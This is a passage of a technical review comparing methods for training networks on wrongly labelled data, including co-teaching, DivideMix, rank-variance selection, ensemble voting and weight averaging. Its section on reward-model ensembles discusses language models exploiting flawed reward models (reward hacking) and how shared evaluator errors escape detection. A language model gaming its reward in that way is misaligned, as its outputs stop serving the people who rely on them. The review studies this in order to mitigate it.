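3. For examples whose labels are probably right, train towards a mixture of the label, with weight w, and the network's own prediction, with weight 1 − w.
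4. For the rest, replace the label with the average of both networks' predictions.

Suppose an image has the label "frog" with w = 0.6, and the network gives "ship" 0.8 and "frog" 0.2. The training target becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 for "frog" and 0.32 for "ship". *SemiNLL* (2020) describes a variant that divides the data again for every batch, so the networks can use what they have just learned to divide the next batch.

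### Agreement over time on new inputs

In *United We Stand*, Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023), the same team that built DisagreeNet, save copies of each network throughout training, run all the copies on a new input and choose the class with the most votes. They call this max agreement prediction, or MAP. A network that ends up wrong because it memorised wrong labels has often given the right answer for many earlier passes through the training data, while its late mistakes tend to differ from those of the other networks and change from one pass to the next.

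The comparison below uses ensembles of five networks, all trained on the full dataset. QNLI is a text task in which the model decides whether a passage answers a question.

| Dataset and wrong labels | One network | Averaged probabilities at the end of training | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 85.4% | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random | 43.5% | 56.6% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% pair noise | 59.7% | 63.3% | 85.6% |
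| CIFAR-100, 40% pair noise | 47.5% | 52.9% | 57.5% |
| QNLI, 40% random | 74.5% | 74.3% | 82.5% |
| Clothing1M, about 38% real errors | 65.1% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Animal-10N, about 8% real errors | 86.0% | 87.9% | 87.4% |

MAP helps most where ordinary training does the most damage, and on Animal-10N it was slightly worse than averaging probabilities. It often beat an ensemble stopped at its most accurate point in training, which suggests that the networks keep learning useful patterns while they memorise wrong labels. With 40% pair noise, though, even MAP's accuracy fell late in training.

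Some of MAP's advantage comes from using many saved copies of each network. Stern and colleagues therefore compared it with ordinary majority votes, adding networks to the vote until more no longer helped. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, MAP with five networks was still more accurate, at 90.0% against 84.2%. On CIFAR-100 with 20% random noise, the larger vote reached 77.3%, more than MAP with five networks and almost the same as MAP with networks added in the same way (77.4%). MAP can also improve other defences against noisy labels. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with 60% of the labels wrong, it raised the accuracy of an ensemble trained with the early-learning method of Liu and colleagues from 33.3% to 47.2%.

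### When networks agree that a label is hard

Variation between networks can be a sign of a correct label or a wrong one, depending on the stage of training. Early on, no network has memorised the wrong labels, so every network has a high loss on them, and the networks differ most on correctly labelled examples near the boundary between classes. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) looks at this stage and treats variation as a sign of a correct label. Later, the networks memorise wrong labels at different times, so those become the examples on which they differ. DisagreeNet looks at this later stage and treats variation as a sign of a wrong label.

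The method trains three small networks for 20 passes through the training data and ranks all the examples by loss in each network, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. It then scores each example in one of two ways. The rank variance is the variance of the example's three ranks. The total rank variance is r(1 − r), where r is the example's average rank, so it is highest for examples of medium difficulty.

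| Example | Ranks in the three networks | Rank variance | Total rank variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right label | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Near a class boundary, right label | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Wrong label | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Wrong label that one network has fitted | 0.35, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Both scores are typically low for a wrongly labeled example. But if only one network has fitted the wrong label, the example's rank variance can be higher than a useful example's, while its total rank variance is still lower.

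Horváth and colleagues tested the scores on CIFAR-10 after changing the labels of the 25% of images that had the largest effect on a separate network's weights. This is a harder test than random label noise. In most of the tests, they kept a quarter of the data and trained a larger network on it for the same number of updates as on the full set.

| Training data | Share of wrong labels | Accuracy |
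|---|---|---|
| All the data | 25% | 74.9% |
| A random quarter | 25% | 74.7% |
| The quarter with the highest average loss rank | 87% | 9.0% |
| The quarter with the smallest losses, by DivideMix's rule | 0.05% | 77.4% |
| The quarter with the highest rank variance | 7% | 81.9% |
| The quarter with the highest total rank variance | 4% | 85.9% |
| All the data, with full DivideMix | 25% | 84.8% |

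Total rank variance from a single small network gave 83.1%, so using three added nearly 3 percentage points.

They also used rank variance to decide how often the network sees each example, scaling the updates so that their average stayed the same. This reached 84.5% accuracy, close to full DivideMix, in about a fifth of the training time. The network reproduced 15% of the wrong labels, compared with 94% after ordinary training. They hypothesize that the network can override a few large updates from a wrong label more easily than many small ones. When all the labels were right, the method lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

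To test whether the networks needed different architectures, Horváth and colleagues compared three copies of one small architecture, three copies of another, and a mixture of three architectures. The first two trios led to accuracies of 80.9% and 83.1%, and the mixture to 81.9%. In every case, between 6% and 8% of the selected data had wrong labels. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, different architectures did not disagree more about examples near the boundary. Different starting weights and a different order of examples produced enough disagreement. The test covered one noise setting, with only two runs for each of the identical trios.

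### Which methods find the most wrong labels

Most papers compare a new method with only a few older ones. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) is a broader comparison on 17 combinations of dataset and noise, covering images and tabular data. Each method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, and its score was the share of wrong labels it missed.

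No method performed best in every case. The most reliable was the paper's new combination, which needs only one training run. It averages the network's predicted probabilities over all passes, then compares the average for the given label with the average for the strongest alternative. The table compares this method with the loss at the end of training, which co-teaching and DivideMix base their choices on.

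| Dataset and wrong labels | Missed using the final loss | Missed using averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pair noise | 13.3% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pair noise | 49.3% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | 15.8% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, 38% real errors | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N (food photographs), 19% real errors | 43.8% | 35.1% |

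Judging each example with a network that had not trained on it, as Brodley and Friedl did, usually made detection worse, likely in part because each network had less data to learn from. But on three tabular datasets, where the networks had memorised many wrong labels, it helped methods that use information from a single point in training.

The benchmark covers only detection, so it does not rank co-teaching or DivideMix as complete training methods. It also omits methods that compare several independently trained networks, such as DisagreeNet. Still, its results agree with Lee and Chung's finding that a single network's history provides much of the signal. Horváth and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 with 40% human labeling errors, where the best way to choose a quarter of the data was a margin averaged over training. It gave 76.9% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for rank variance and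 66.8% for total rank variance.

### How these methods fail

All of these methods can discard examples that are hard but correctly labelled. In tests by Horváth and colleagues, DivideMix's selection rule chose the cleanest quarter of the data, but the network trained on it was 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the one trained on the quarter with the highest total rank variance. The clean quarter was mostly easy images, which teach a network little about the boundaries between classes. The averaged margin has the same weakness. When every CIFAR-10 label was correct, training on the quarter it selected gave 80.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for a random quarter.

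Networks that train together can also become too similar for one to filter out the other's errors. Xingrui Yu and colleagues reported in 2019 that the two networks in co-teaching gradually converge, until each is in effect selecting its own examples. Their remedy, Co-teaching+, selects small-loss examples only from those on which the two networks still disagree. DisagreeNet and the rank scores avoid the problem because their networks never exchange examples.

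Independent training does not help once the networks have memorised the wrong labels, because they then all agree with a wrong label and have a small loss on it, just as they would on a right one. Horváth and colleagues tested how the selection changes as networks approach that point by calculating the rank variance later in training. With eight networks, the selected quarter contained 3% wrong labels after 10 passes, 10% after 20 and 21% after 30. After 100 passes it contained 32%, which is worse than choosing at random. With three networks the share after 100 passes was 16%, so adding networks made a late selection worse. These figures come from a single run, in which the learning rate rose again after the 40th pass.

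A wrong label can be so common that the networks learn it as if it were correct. In the part of Clothing1M that Pickler and colleagues used, one class has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most of the methods did no better than chance on that class.

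## Does averaging predictions help when every model saw the same wrong labels?

Networks that have all memorised the same wrong label agree on it, so no filter that looks for disagreement will catch it. Ramé and colleagues argue in *WARM* that prediction averaging fails too, since the average of several models that reproduce a wrong label also reproduces it. They write that prediction averaging "simply memorizes the corrupted samples" and does not make reward models more robust to label noise.

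Averaging predictions often lowers error on new data even when every model was trained on the same wrong labels, as it did for Stern and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

### Shared noise against independent noise

The most direct test compares an ensemble whose members all see the same wrong labels with one whose members each get different wrong labels, chosen at random. For random-feature regression, d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated the noise variance of the first ensemble as S + (V − S)/K, where K is the number of members, V is the noise variance of a single member, and S is the part the members share, which averaging cannot remove. In the second ensemble, the members' responses to the noise are uncorrelated, so the variance is V/K. The gap between the two is S(1 − 1/K), which approaches S as the number of members grows.

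With the invented values used earlier, V = 1.0 and S = 0.3, averaging five members gives a noise variance of 0.44 if they share their wrong labels and 0.20 if they don't.

Researchers have tested this with deep networks on an image classification task, combining the members' outputs by a geometric mean. Ensembles whose members all saw the same wrong labels reduced the double descent peak almost as much as ensembles whose members had independent label noise. This fits the theory, which predicts that averaging removes almost all of the noise variance near the peak. The result is weaker evidence about much wider networks, where the theory predicts there is little for averaging to remove.

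Independent label errors are also hard to obtain outside an experiment. Giving ten ensemble members independent errors requires labelling every example ten separate times, and anyone with ten labels per example could clean the data by majority vote before training.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon extend their theory of training time to noisy labels that all members share. At the interpolation threshold, label noise with variance σ² adds to both the growing part of the error, which averaging reduces, and the bounded part that all members share. After long training, the addition to the shared part is:

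shared noise error = σ²(1/q − 1)

Here q lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how quickly the features weaken. If the variance of the kth strongest feature is proportional to 1/kᵇ, then q = 1/b and the shared error is (b − 1)σ². For b = 2, the value in their simulations, the shared error is σ², so even an infinitely large ensemble would have an error from label noise as large as the noise in one label. More training data would not reduce this term, because at the threshold the model grows along with the data. The derivation assumes fixed features and some regularity conditions that they did not prove.

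### Reward models with a quarter of the labels wrong

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested shared label noise in language-model training. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, chose the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. The researchers treated these choices as correct, then mislabelled 25% of the pairs.

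They trained much smaller reward models on this data, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, so all five saw the same wrong labels. The members also shared hyperparameters and differed only in the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples.

They compared three ways of combining the members' scores. The mean is ordinary prediction averaging. The worst case takes the lowest score. The uncertainty penalty subtracts a constant (0.5 in the table below) times the variance of the scores from their mean. If the five scores for an answer are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the mean is 3, the worst case is 2, and the penalised score is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. The last two rules are conservative because they give a high score only when the members agree on it.

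Coste and colleagues used the combined scores to pick the best of 12,500 answers from a language model, and separately as the reward in reinforcement learning. They then used the gold model to compare these answers with those obtained using single reward models. A win rate of 50% would mean the ensemble made no difference.

| Use of the scores | Size of each member | Wrong labels | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty penalty |
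|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12,500 | 44 million | none | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| Best of 12,500 | 44 million | 25% | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best of 12,500 | 7 million | 25% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best of 12,500 | 1.3 billion | 25% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44 million | none | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44 million | 25% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
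| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 25% | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 25% | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The "Mean" column shows the effect of averaging alone, and the next two columns show what conservative scoring adds. When the ensemble picked the best of many answers, averaging accounted for most of the gain. With the largest members, averaging raised the win rate 22 points above 50%, and the uncertainty penalty added less than two more points.

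In reinforcement learning, the contribution of averaging depended on the size of the ensemble's members. With the smallest members, averaging gained almost nothing, and nearly all of the improvement came from conservative scoring. With the largest, averaging and conservative scoring each contributed about half. The standard deviations are around 3 points, so the differences between the scoring rules at 44 million parameters could be chance. To reach its best result there, mean scoring also needed a penalty for diverging from the starting model that was ten times as strong as the other rules needed.

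The gain from averaging was somewhat larger with noise than without it. For the 44-million-parameter members, the win rate rose from 54.9% to 57.8% in best-of-N sampling, with standard deviations of about 1 point. One would expect such a difference if averaging cancels some of the effect of the wrong labels as well as the ordinary variation between models.

Averaging did not prevent reward hacking, however. With 25% wrong labels, the chosen answers eventually got worse as the averaging ensemble searched through more candidates, while both conservative rules prevented this decline. One member that greatly overrates a bad answer can raise the mean, but the worst-case score stays low as long as a single member judges the answer correctly. The ensembles also kept their advantage in a test with 35% wrong labels.

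Coste and colleagues also measured how much the members' scores varied during reinforcement learning. At the start, the variance was much higher with 25% wrong labels than with correct ones. The same wrong labels had therefore affected the five models differently, as they must for averaging to help. The variance then grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% with an uncertainty penalty.

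Results improved noticeably from three ensemble members to four but hardly at all from four to five. The point of diminishing returns was therefore four members, not the three that *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* used.

### Later tests

There is less evidence from other kinds of task, but it also suggests that averaging helps. *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) trained networks to estimate a physical quantity from measurements, after adding random errors to the training labels. A single network was more accurate than its labels, and an ensemble was more accurate still for most values of the quantity.

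Yang, Miao and Bordelon trained 20 language models on the same 20 million words and word pieces. When they averaged K models, the part of the loss that averaging could remove shrank roughly as 1/K, whether the models saw the text in the same order or each in its own order. That removable part grew about tenfold over 40 passes through the text. They added no wrong labels, but the experiment shows that models differ more as they overfit the same data.

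Ensembles may help less when the reward models are larger. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a single reward model with 8 billion parameters stayed close to its noise-free performance when 25% of the labels were corrupted at random. It scored 0.804 and 0.655 on two standard tests of reward models, where guessing would give about 0.5. The ensemble members that Coste and colleagues trained were at most a sixth of that size.

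### Fitting the wrong labels and predicting new data

Both sides can be right because they measured different things. Ramé and colleagues based their claim on how often a model reproduces wrong training labels, while Coste and colleagues looked at answers to new prompts. The ambiguity decomposition of Krogh and Vedelsby applies to both, because the algebra holds for any target, including the true value or a wrong training label.

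Suppose three models are trained on an example whose true value is 0 but whose label is 1. All three partly memorise the label and predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for that example. On a new example whose true value is also 0, they predict 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Example | Target | Mean squared error of the members | Spread of the members | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Wrong label, 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
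| Training | True value, 0 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| New | True value, 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

On the training example, the squared error of the averaged prediction is 0.02 lower than the members' average squared error, whether measured against the wrong label or the true value. This difference equals the spread of the members' predictions. Squared error penalises large misses heavily, so scatter in either direction raises the members' average error, whatever the target.

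Models that fit the same training labels closely make nearly the same predictions on the training examples, so averaging hardly changes what they have memorised. On new examples their predictions may differ a lot, and averaging can then remove much of their error. If every model fits every label exactly, the average reproduces every wrong label, however many models there are, but it can still be far more accurate than any of them on new data.

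Voting can increase memorisation of wrong labels while improving accuracy on new examples. If five models each reproduce a given wrong label with probability 0.9, independently of one another, the majority reproduces it about 99% of the time. If each is right on a new example with probability 0.8, again independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

Ramé and colleagues compared prediction averaging mainly with weight averaging, whereas Coste and colleagues compared it with single models. An ensemble can predict better than each of its members but worse than a single model that averages their weights.

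The number of models also matters, because averaging K predictions removes a share 1 − 1/K of the removable error. That share is half for the pairs that Ramé and colleagues tested and 80% for the groups of five in the other experiments. The finding that prediction averaging leaves wrong labels memorised still stands, but it does not show that averaging fails to make models more robust to label noise.

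### How large is the shared part?

The remaining dispute is how much of the damage averaging leaves behind in real networks. Stern and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise, their largest majority vote was about ten percentage points less accurate than their network trained only on the correctly labelled images. If the two set-ups are comparable, the fully trained networks shared those ten points of error, and a larger ensemble would not have removed them.

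*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) suggests where such errors might come from. It examined image networks' predictions both at each training image and in the region around it. Large networks confidently predicted the wrong label throughout a large region around a mislabelled image. If several members do this around the same image, their average will be wrong there too. Large networks still had a low test error overall because they had become better around the correctly labelled images. The paper measured single networks, so it does not show how far the affected regions of different members overlap.

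*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of K unbiased reward models grows, the language model trained on it approaches the best achievable true reward, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√K. If the reward models share a bias, training converges instead to whatever their biased average rewards most. Models trained on the same wrong labels share a bias even when the label noise is random, because their average over all possible starting weights still depends on which labels were wrong.

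*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows how shared errors affect the search for a high-scoring answer. If the members' errors are not too extreme, an ensemble overrates the highest-scoring of N answers by at most about √(2v·ln N) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. For N = 12,500 and members whose errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, this bound is 4.3 for one member and 3.4 for five. Adding more members cannot bring it below about 3.1, because they share part of their error.

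They also prove that disagreement cannot reveal the error that all members share. If every member overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and no member had overrated it. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information about quality. The conservative rules are therefore limited too. When all members make the same mistake, it adds no disagreement, so an uncertainty penalty does not correct for it, and taking the lowest of five inflated scores still gives an inflated score.

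### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would combine the comparisons that researchers have so far made separately.

1. Fine-tune 20 copies of one pretrained model on data whose true labels are known, with the same 25% of the labels wrong for every copy.
2. Train 20 more with the same seeds, but choose the wrong labels separately for each copy.
3. Within each group, combine 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 members, once by averaging their predictions and once by averaging their weights.
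4. For every combination, measure how many wrong training labels it reproduces and its error on new, correctly labelled data.

Repeating this at several model sizes and stages of training would show whether the shared part is small only near the double descent peak. In the second group, an image mislabelled for one member would usually be correctly labelled for the others, so the memorised fraction would have to be counted separately for each member's set of wrong labels.

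The test labels would have to be very accurate. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the test labels look exactly like an error shared by all members, so a noisy test set would make the shared error seem larger than it is. Using a gold model to produce the labels, as Coste and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the gold model defines the correct answers.

*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) already has much of the material for the shared-noise half. It trained 64 networks at each of 13 widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong and averaged their predicted probabilities. Image networks trained from scratch would not work for the weight-averaging half, because its members must share their pretraining.

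If averaging the predictions of 20 members gives the two groups nearly the same error on new data, then the error the members share is small, and adding members is enough to deal with random noise. If the group with shared noise levels off at a higher error, and averaging its members' weights lowers that error further, then weight averaging removes damage that prediction averaging cannot, as Ramé and colleagues argue.

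## Is diversity the cause, or would one regularised model do as well?

Comparing ensembles with each other does not show that an ensemble was needed. Someone with enough compute to train five networks could instead train one with five times as many parameters, or regularise a single network so that it memorises fewer wrong labels. Sceptics argue that one such model does as well, and that developers should not aim for diversity.

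### One larger network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, 2022) examined the claim that ensembles cope better than single networks with data unlike their training data. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using pictures from other sources and pictures with added blur or fog. A single network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures closely predicts its accuracy on these unfamiliar ones, and the same relationship held for ensembles. An ensemble was more robust than its members, but no more robust than a larger single network with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures.

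They also compared the gains picture by picture. An average of four copies of a standard network had almost the same overall error as one wider network, and their gains over the standard network were mostly on the same pictures. Disagreement between the ensemble's members therefore predicted where the wider network would help. This suggests that members disagree about difficult pictures, and that a wider network can make the same gains on them.

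These tests altered the test pictures, not the training labels, so they bear on label noise only by analogy. The sceptics' theoretical case is strongest for models with fixed features. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* analyses what happens when a fixed total number of random features is divided evenly among K models and the penalty on large weights is tuned for each K. A single model always has the lowest error, and the error rises with K. An ensemble can do better only if it has more features in total, as the infinite ensemble of d'Ascoli and colleagues did when it beat a single model with the best penalty.

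### Training members to disagree

Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition also has a version for classification. Under cross-entropy, a member's loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, and:

ensemble loss = mean loss of the members − diversity

In this formula, diversity is zero when the members agree and grows as their predictions spread out. Rewarding members for disagreeing during training helps only if diversity rises by more than the members' mean loss does.

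On easy examples, making the members disagree usually raises the ensemble's loss. Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.95, so the ensemble's cross-entropy loss is 0.05. If training pushes one member down to 0.55, the other can rise to 1 at most. Diversity rises from 0 to 0.04, but the members' mean loss rises to 0.30 and the ensemble's loss to 0.25. On a hard example where both members start at 0.5, they can move to 0.1 and 0.9 without changing their average probability, so the ensemble's loss stays the same.

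Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of diversity in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, using nearly 600 ensembles and four training methods that encourage or discourage it. With large networks, encouraging diversity consistently made the ensemble worse, while discouraging it did little harm and sometimes helped. With very small networks, encouraging diversity improved the ensemble. Their explanation is that most of a large network's predictions are already confident and correct, so forcing the networks to disagree is more likely to make them worse. Abe also reports in *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity* that encouraging diversity "almost always yields worse ensembles".

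The 2023 study also covered diversity that does not weaken the individual members. From a pool of 304 networks, Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles, some with one architecture and some with several. Mixing architectures helped slightly, but using stronger members helped far more, even though stronger members were less diverse. For decision trees, by contrast, the best ensembles were the most diverse.

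Language models behave like the large image networks. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) rewarded disagreement between ensemble members. They found that this increased diversity at every model size, but the members' higher losses largely cancelled the benefit.

Another approach is to train all the members together to minimise the loss of their average. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared this with independent training for eight architectures on ImageNet. Joint training was less accurate every time, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Five copies of one standard network reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained together.

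Jointly trained models can appear diverse because their errors cancel out, a problem called learner collusion. Suppose two models that estimate a person's age both answer 12. If one adds 100 to every answer and the other subtracts 100, their average is still 12, but their diversity is much higher. Joint training does not penalise these offsets because it scores only the average. On new data, the offsets may no longer match. If they are +100 and −94, they raise the average by three years.

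Jeffares and colleagues also report, citing earlier work, that resampling the training data does not help deep ensembles.

None of these studies of diversity added wrong labels to the training data, and doing so could change the results. Label noise increases the variance between networks and leaves fewer predictions that are both confident and correct, so disagreement may do less harm. Resampling would also remove some wrong labels from each member's data. These are reasons to repeat the experiments with noisy labels, but they don't show that the results would reverse.

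### Why correlation is not enough

Diversity and robustness to label noise can rise together without one causing the other. Part of the link follows from the formula, which defines diversity as the ensemble's gain over its average member. Plotting diversity against that gain would show a perfect correlation for any set of models, however poor.

Other factors can affect both how much networks disagree and how much averaging helps. More label noise, or longer training once networks start to overfit, increases disagreement and leaves more error for averaging to remove. Member accuracy can also hide or reverse the relationship, as in Dietterich's experiments, where boosting produced very diverse trees but coped worst with wrong labels.

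Even a comparison at one noise rate is misleading if the more diverse ensemble also has stronger members, because member strength affects the ensemble's loss too. For example, an ensemble with a mean member loss of 0.50 and diversity of 0.10 has a loss of 0.40. One with a mean member loss of 0.35 and diversity of 0.04 has a loss of 0.31, despite its lower diversity.

### One network against wrong labels

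The most direct evidence for the sceptics comes from single networks trained on noisy labels. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, kept a running average of one network's weights during training:

new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × current weights

With α = 0.998 and an update every 16 training steps, the average covers roughly the last 8,000 steps. It doesn't affect training, and it needs little more than the memory for a second copy of the network.

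They tested the averaged network on CIFAR-100N, a set of photographs in 100 classes with human labels, about 40% of which are wrong. It reached 65.15% accuracy at the 100th pass through the data, while the learning rate was still high. As the learning rate decayed, the accuracy fell to 55.5%, and by the end the network had memorised all the wrong labels. They attribute the memorisation to the falling learning rate rather than to the extra training.

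The best network without averaging reached only about 55.5%, so averaging added nearly ten points. On the ordinary CIFAR-100 labels, with a smaller network, it added about one. The much larger gain under noise is evidence that averaging helps the model resist wrong labels, beyond making it better in general.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues also compared their results with published ones for specialised methods on human labels, with about 40% errors in both datasets.

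| Method | Networks trained together | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Co-teaching | 2 | 83.8% | 60.3% |
| Moving average, stopped early | 1 | 86.7% | 65.2% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, full version | 2 | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| DivideMix | 2 | 92.6% | 71.1% |

A single network with a moving average did better than co-teaching but worse than the strongest two-network methods. Those methods also correct labels and augment the training images more heavily, so we can't tell from the table how much the second network contributes.

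Kang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, combined three common techniques: a moving average, augmentation (randomly cropping, blurring or recolouring the training pictures), and a learning rate that stays high and then drops suddenly to 1% of its value. They found that a network fits correct labels faster than wrong ones at a high learning rate, but fits the wrong ones faster at a low rate.

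| Wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | One regularised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 88.5% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| 40% random | 82.7% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| 60% random | 76.3% | 85.1% | 87.5% |
| 80% random | 59.3% | 44.2% | 77.4% |
| 40% class-dependent | 83.2% | 77.8% | 92.2% |

The other methods' figures come from an earlier paper that used a slightly different network. At 80% noise, another specialised method still did better, at 83.7%. But when Kang and colleagues kept the pictures whose labels matched the network's predictions and trained on the rest without labels, they beat DivideMix at every noise rate they tested. On CIFAR-100 with 80% random noise, they reached 66.4% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for DivideMix.

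Results like these make some of the ensemble evidence look weaker. The voting method of Stern and colleagues gained more over an ordinary ensemble as overfitting became more severe, so it may gain less when regularisation has already prevented most of the overfitting. Voting might still improve a regularised network, but an ensemble's gain over a badly overfitted network may be a poor guide to its gain over a well-trained one.

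### Larger networks and early stopping

Increasing the size of a network can also limit the damage from noisy labels. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, analysed a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points and has r times as many parameters as examples, where r is fixed.

- With correct labels, training until the classifier fits every example gives an error that shrinks towards zero as the data grow.
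- With a share ρ of the labels flipped, the error of the fully trained classifier stays above a constant, however much data there is.
- If training stops early, within the first pass through the data, the error again shrinks towards zero despite the flipped labels.

The constant in the noisy case is either a fixed number or a value proportional to (ρ/r)·exp(−c·r/ρ), whichever is smaller, where c is another constant. It falls quickly as r grows, so wrong labels may harm larger models less. But this is a lower bound on the error, and it can fall even if the error doesn't. Wen and colleagues rely on earlier proofs for models with far more parameters than examples, which can fit wrong labels and still have a low error.

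Their experiments support this. They flipped 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained a network at several widths, the largest four times the smallest. Wider networks were more accurate at the end of training, but the best accuracy reached at any point during training hardly changed with width. In this experiment, widening the network mainly recovered accuracy that early stopping would have preserved.

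The case for early stopping is older. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proved that, for networks with one hidden layer and suitable data, the weights are still close to their starting values after a few training steps, and the network fits the correct labels while essentially ignoring the wrong ones.

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) hypothesised, based on experiments, that large, deep image networks with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping even when many labels are wrong. Theories of shallow networks predict the opposite, but the hypothesis fits Wen and colleagues' results, in which the gap between best and final accuracy narrows as the network widens. If the hypothesis holds, competitive single networks lose little accuracy by memorising wrong labels, so an ensemble has less lost accuracy to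 recover.

### What ensembles can add

Defenders of ensembles can reply that a moving average also combines models, namely snapshots from one run. While the learning rate is high, the weights keep jumping around a good solution, and averaging cancels the jumps much as averaging separate members cancels their individual errors. The result of Morales-Brotons and colleagues therefore shows that separate runs may be unnecessary, but combining models may still be needed.

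The failure of diversity penalties is not evidence against ordinary ensembles, which rely on different starting weights and a different order of examples. Horváth and colleagues found that even three models with the same architecture disagreed enough to separate useful examples from wrongly labelled ones. Developers can accept the diversity that independent training provides and work on improving the individual models, as Abe and colleagues recommend.

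Ensembling can also add to the benefit of regularisation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied language models that train repeatedly on a fixed amount of text. Ensembles of independently trained models reached a significantly lower loss than the estimated limit for a single regularised model of any size. A single model eight times smaller than the ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit, but it had to be trained to imitate the ensemble.

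Theory also supports this, though only for random-feature models trained on correct labels. Yang and colleagues study such models at the interpolation threshold, trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset, with each member stopped at its best point. They calculate that as computation increases, the number of members should grow at least as fast as each member's training time. In their theory, extra members therefore remain useful even with early stopping.

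Some evidence suggests that the benefits of ensembling and regularisation also add up when labels are noisy. Coste and colleagues combined reward-model ensembles with a small penalty for moving away from the starting language model. With 25% of the labels wrong, the language model's performance stayed close to its best even after 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so they no longer needed to stop training early.

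But the gains from a moving average of the weights and from an ensemble probably overlap. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that two independent runs on CIFAR-100 disagreed on 18.8% of test images without a moving average and on 11.7% with one. These runs used correct labels, but they suggest that a moving average removes some of the variation that an ensemble would otherwise cancel.

The case for ensembles is weakest when data are plentiful. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of language models with larger single models at equal total size or training computation. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss, but the gap narrowed with scale. According to their fitted curves, making a model ten times larger reduces the diversity between independent runs by 17% to 37%, but reduces the loss that a perfect model could avoid by roughly 31% to 51%. Extra size therefore helps less and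 less compared with extra members, and they predict that ensembles will eventually have the lower loss. That prediction assumes the curves hold at larger scales and depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss.

Overfitting may explain the difference between these results. Ensembles did best in the experiments where models trained many times on the same text, which increases the variance that averaging removes. Wrong labels also increase this variance, but none of these language-model comparisons added wrong labels.

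### Diversity at similar member accuracy

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of diversity and member accuracy. A credal ensemble gives each class a range of probabilities, from the lowest to the highest that any member assigns, and treats a wide range as a sign of uncertainty.

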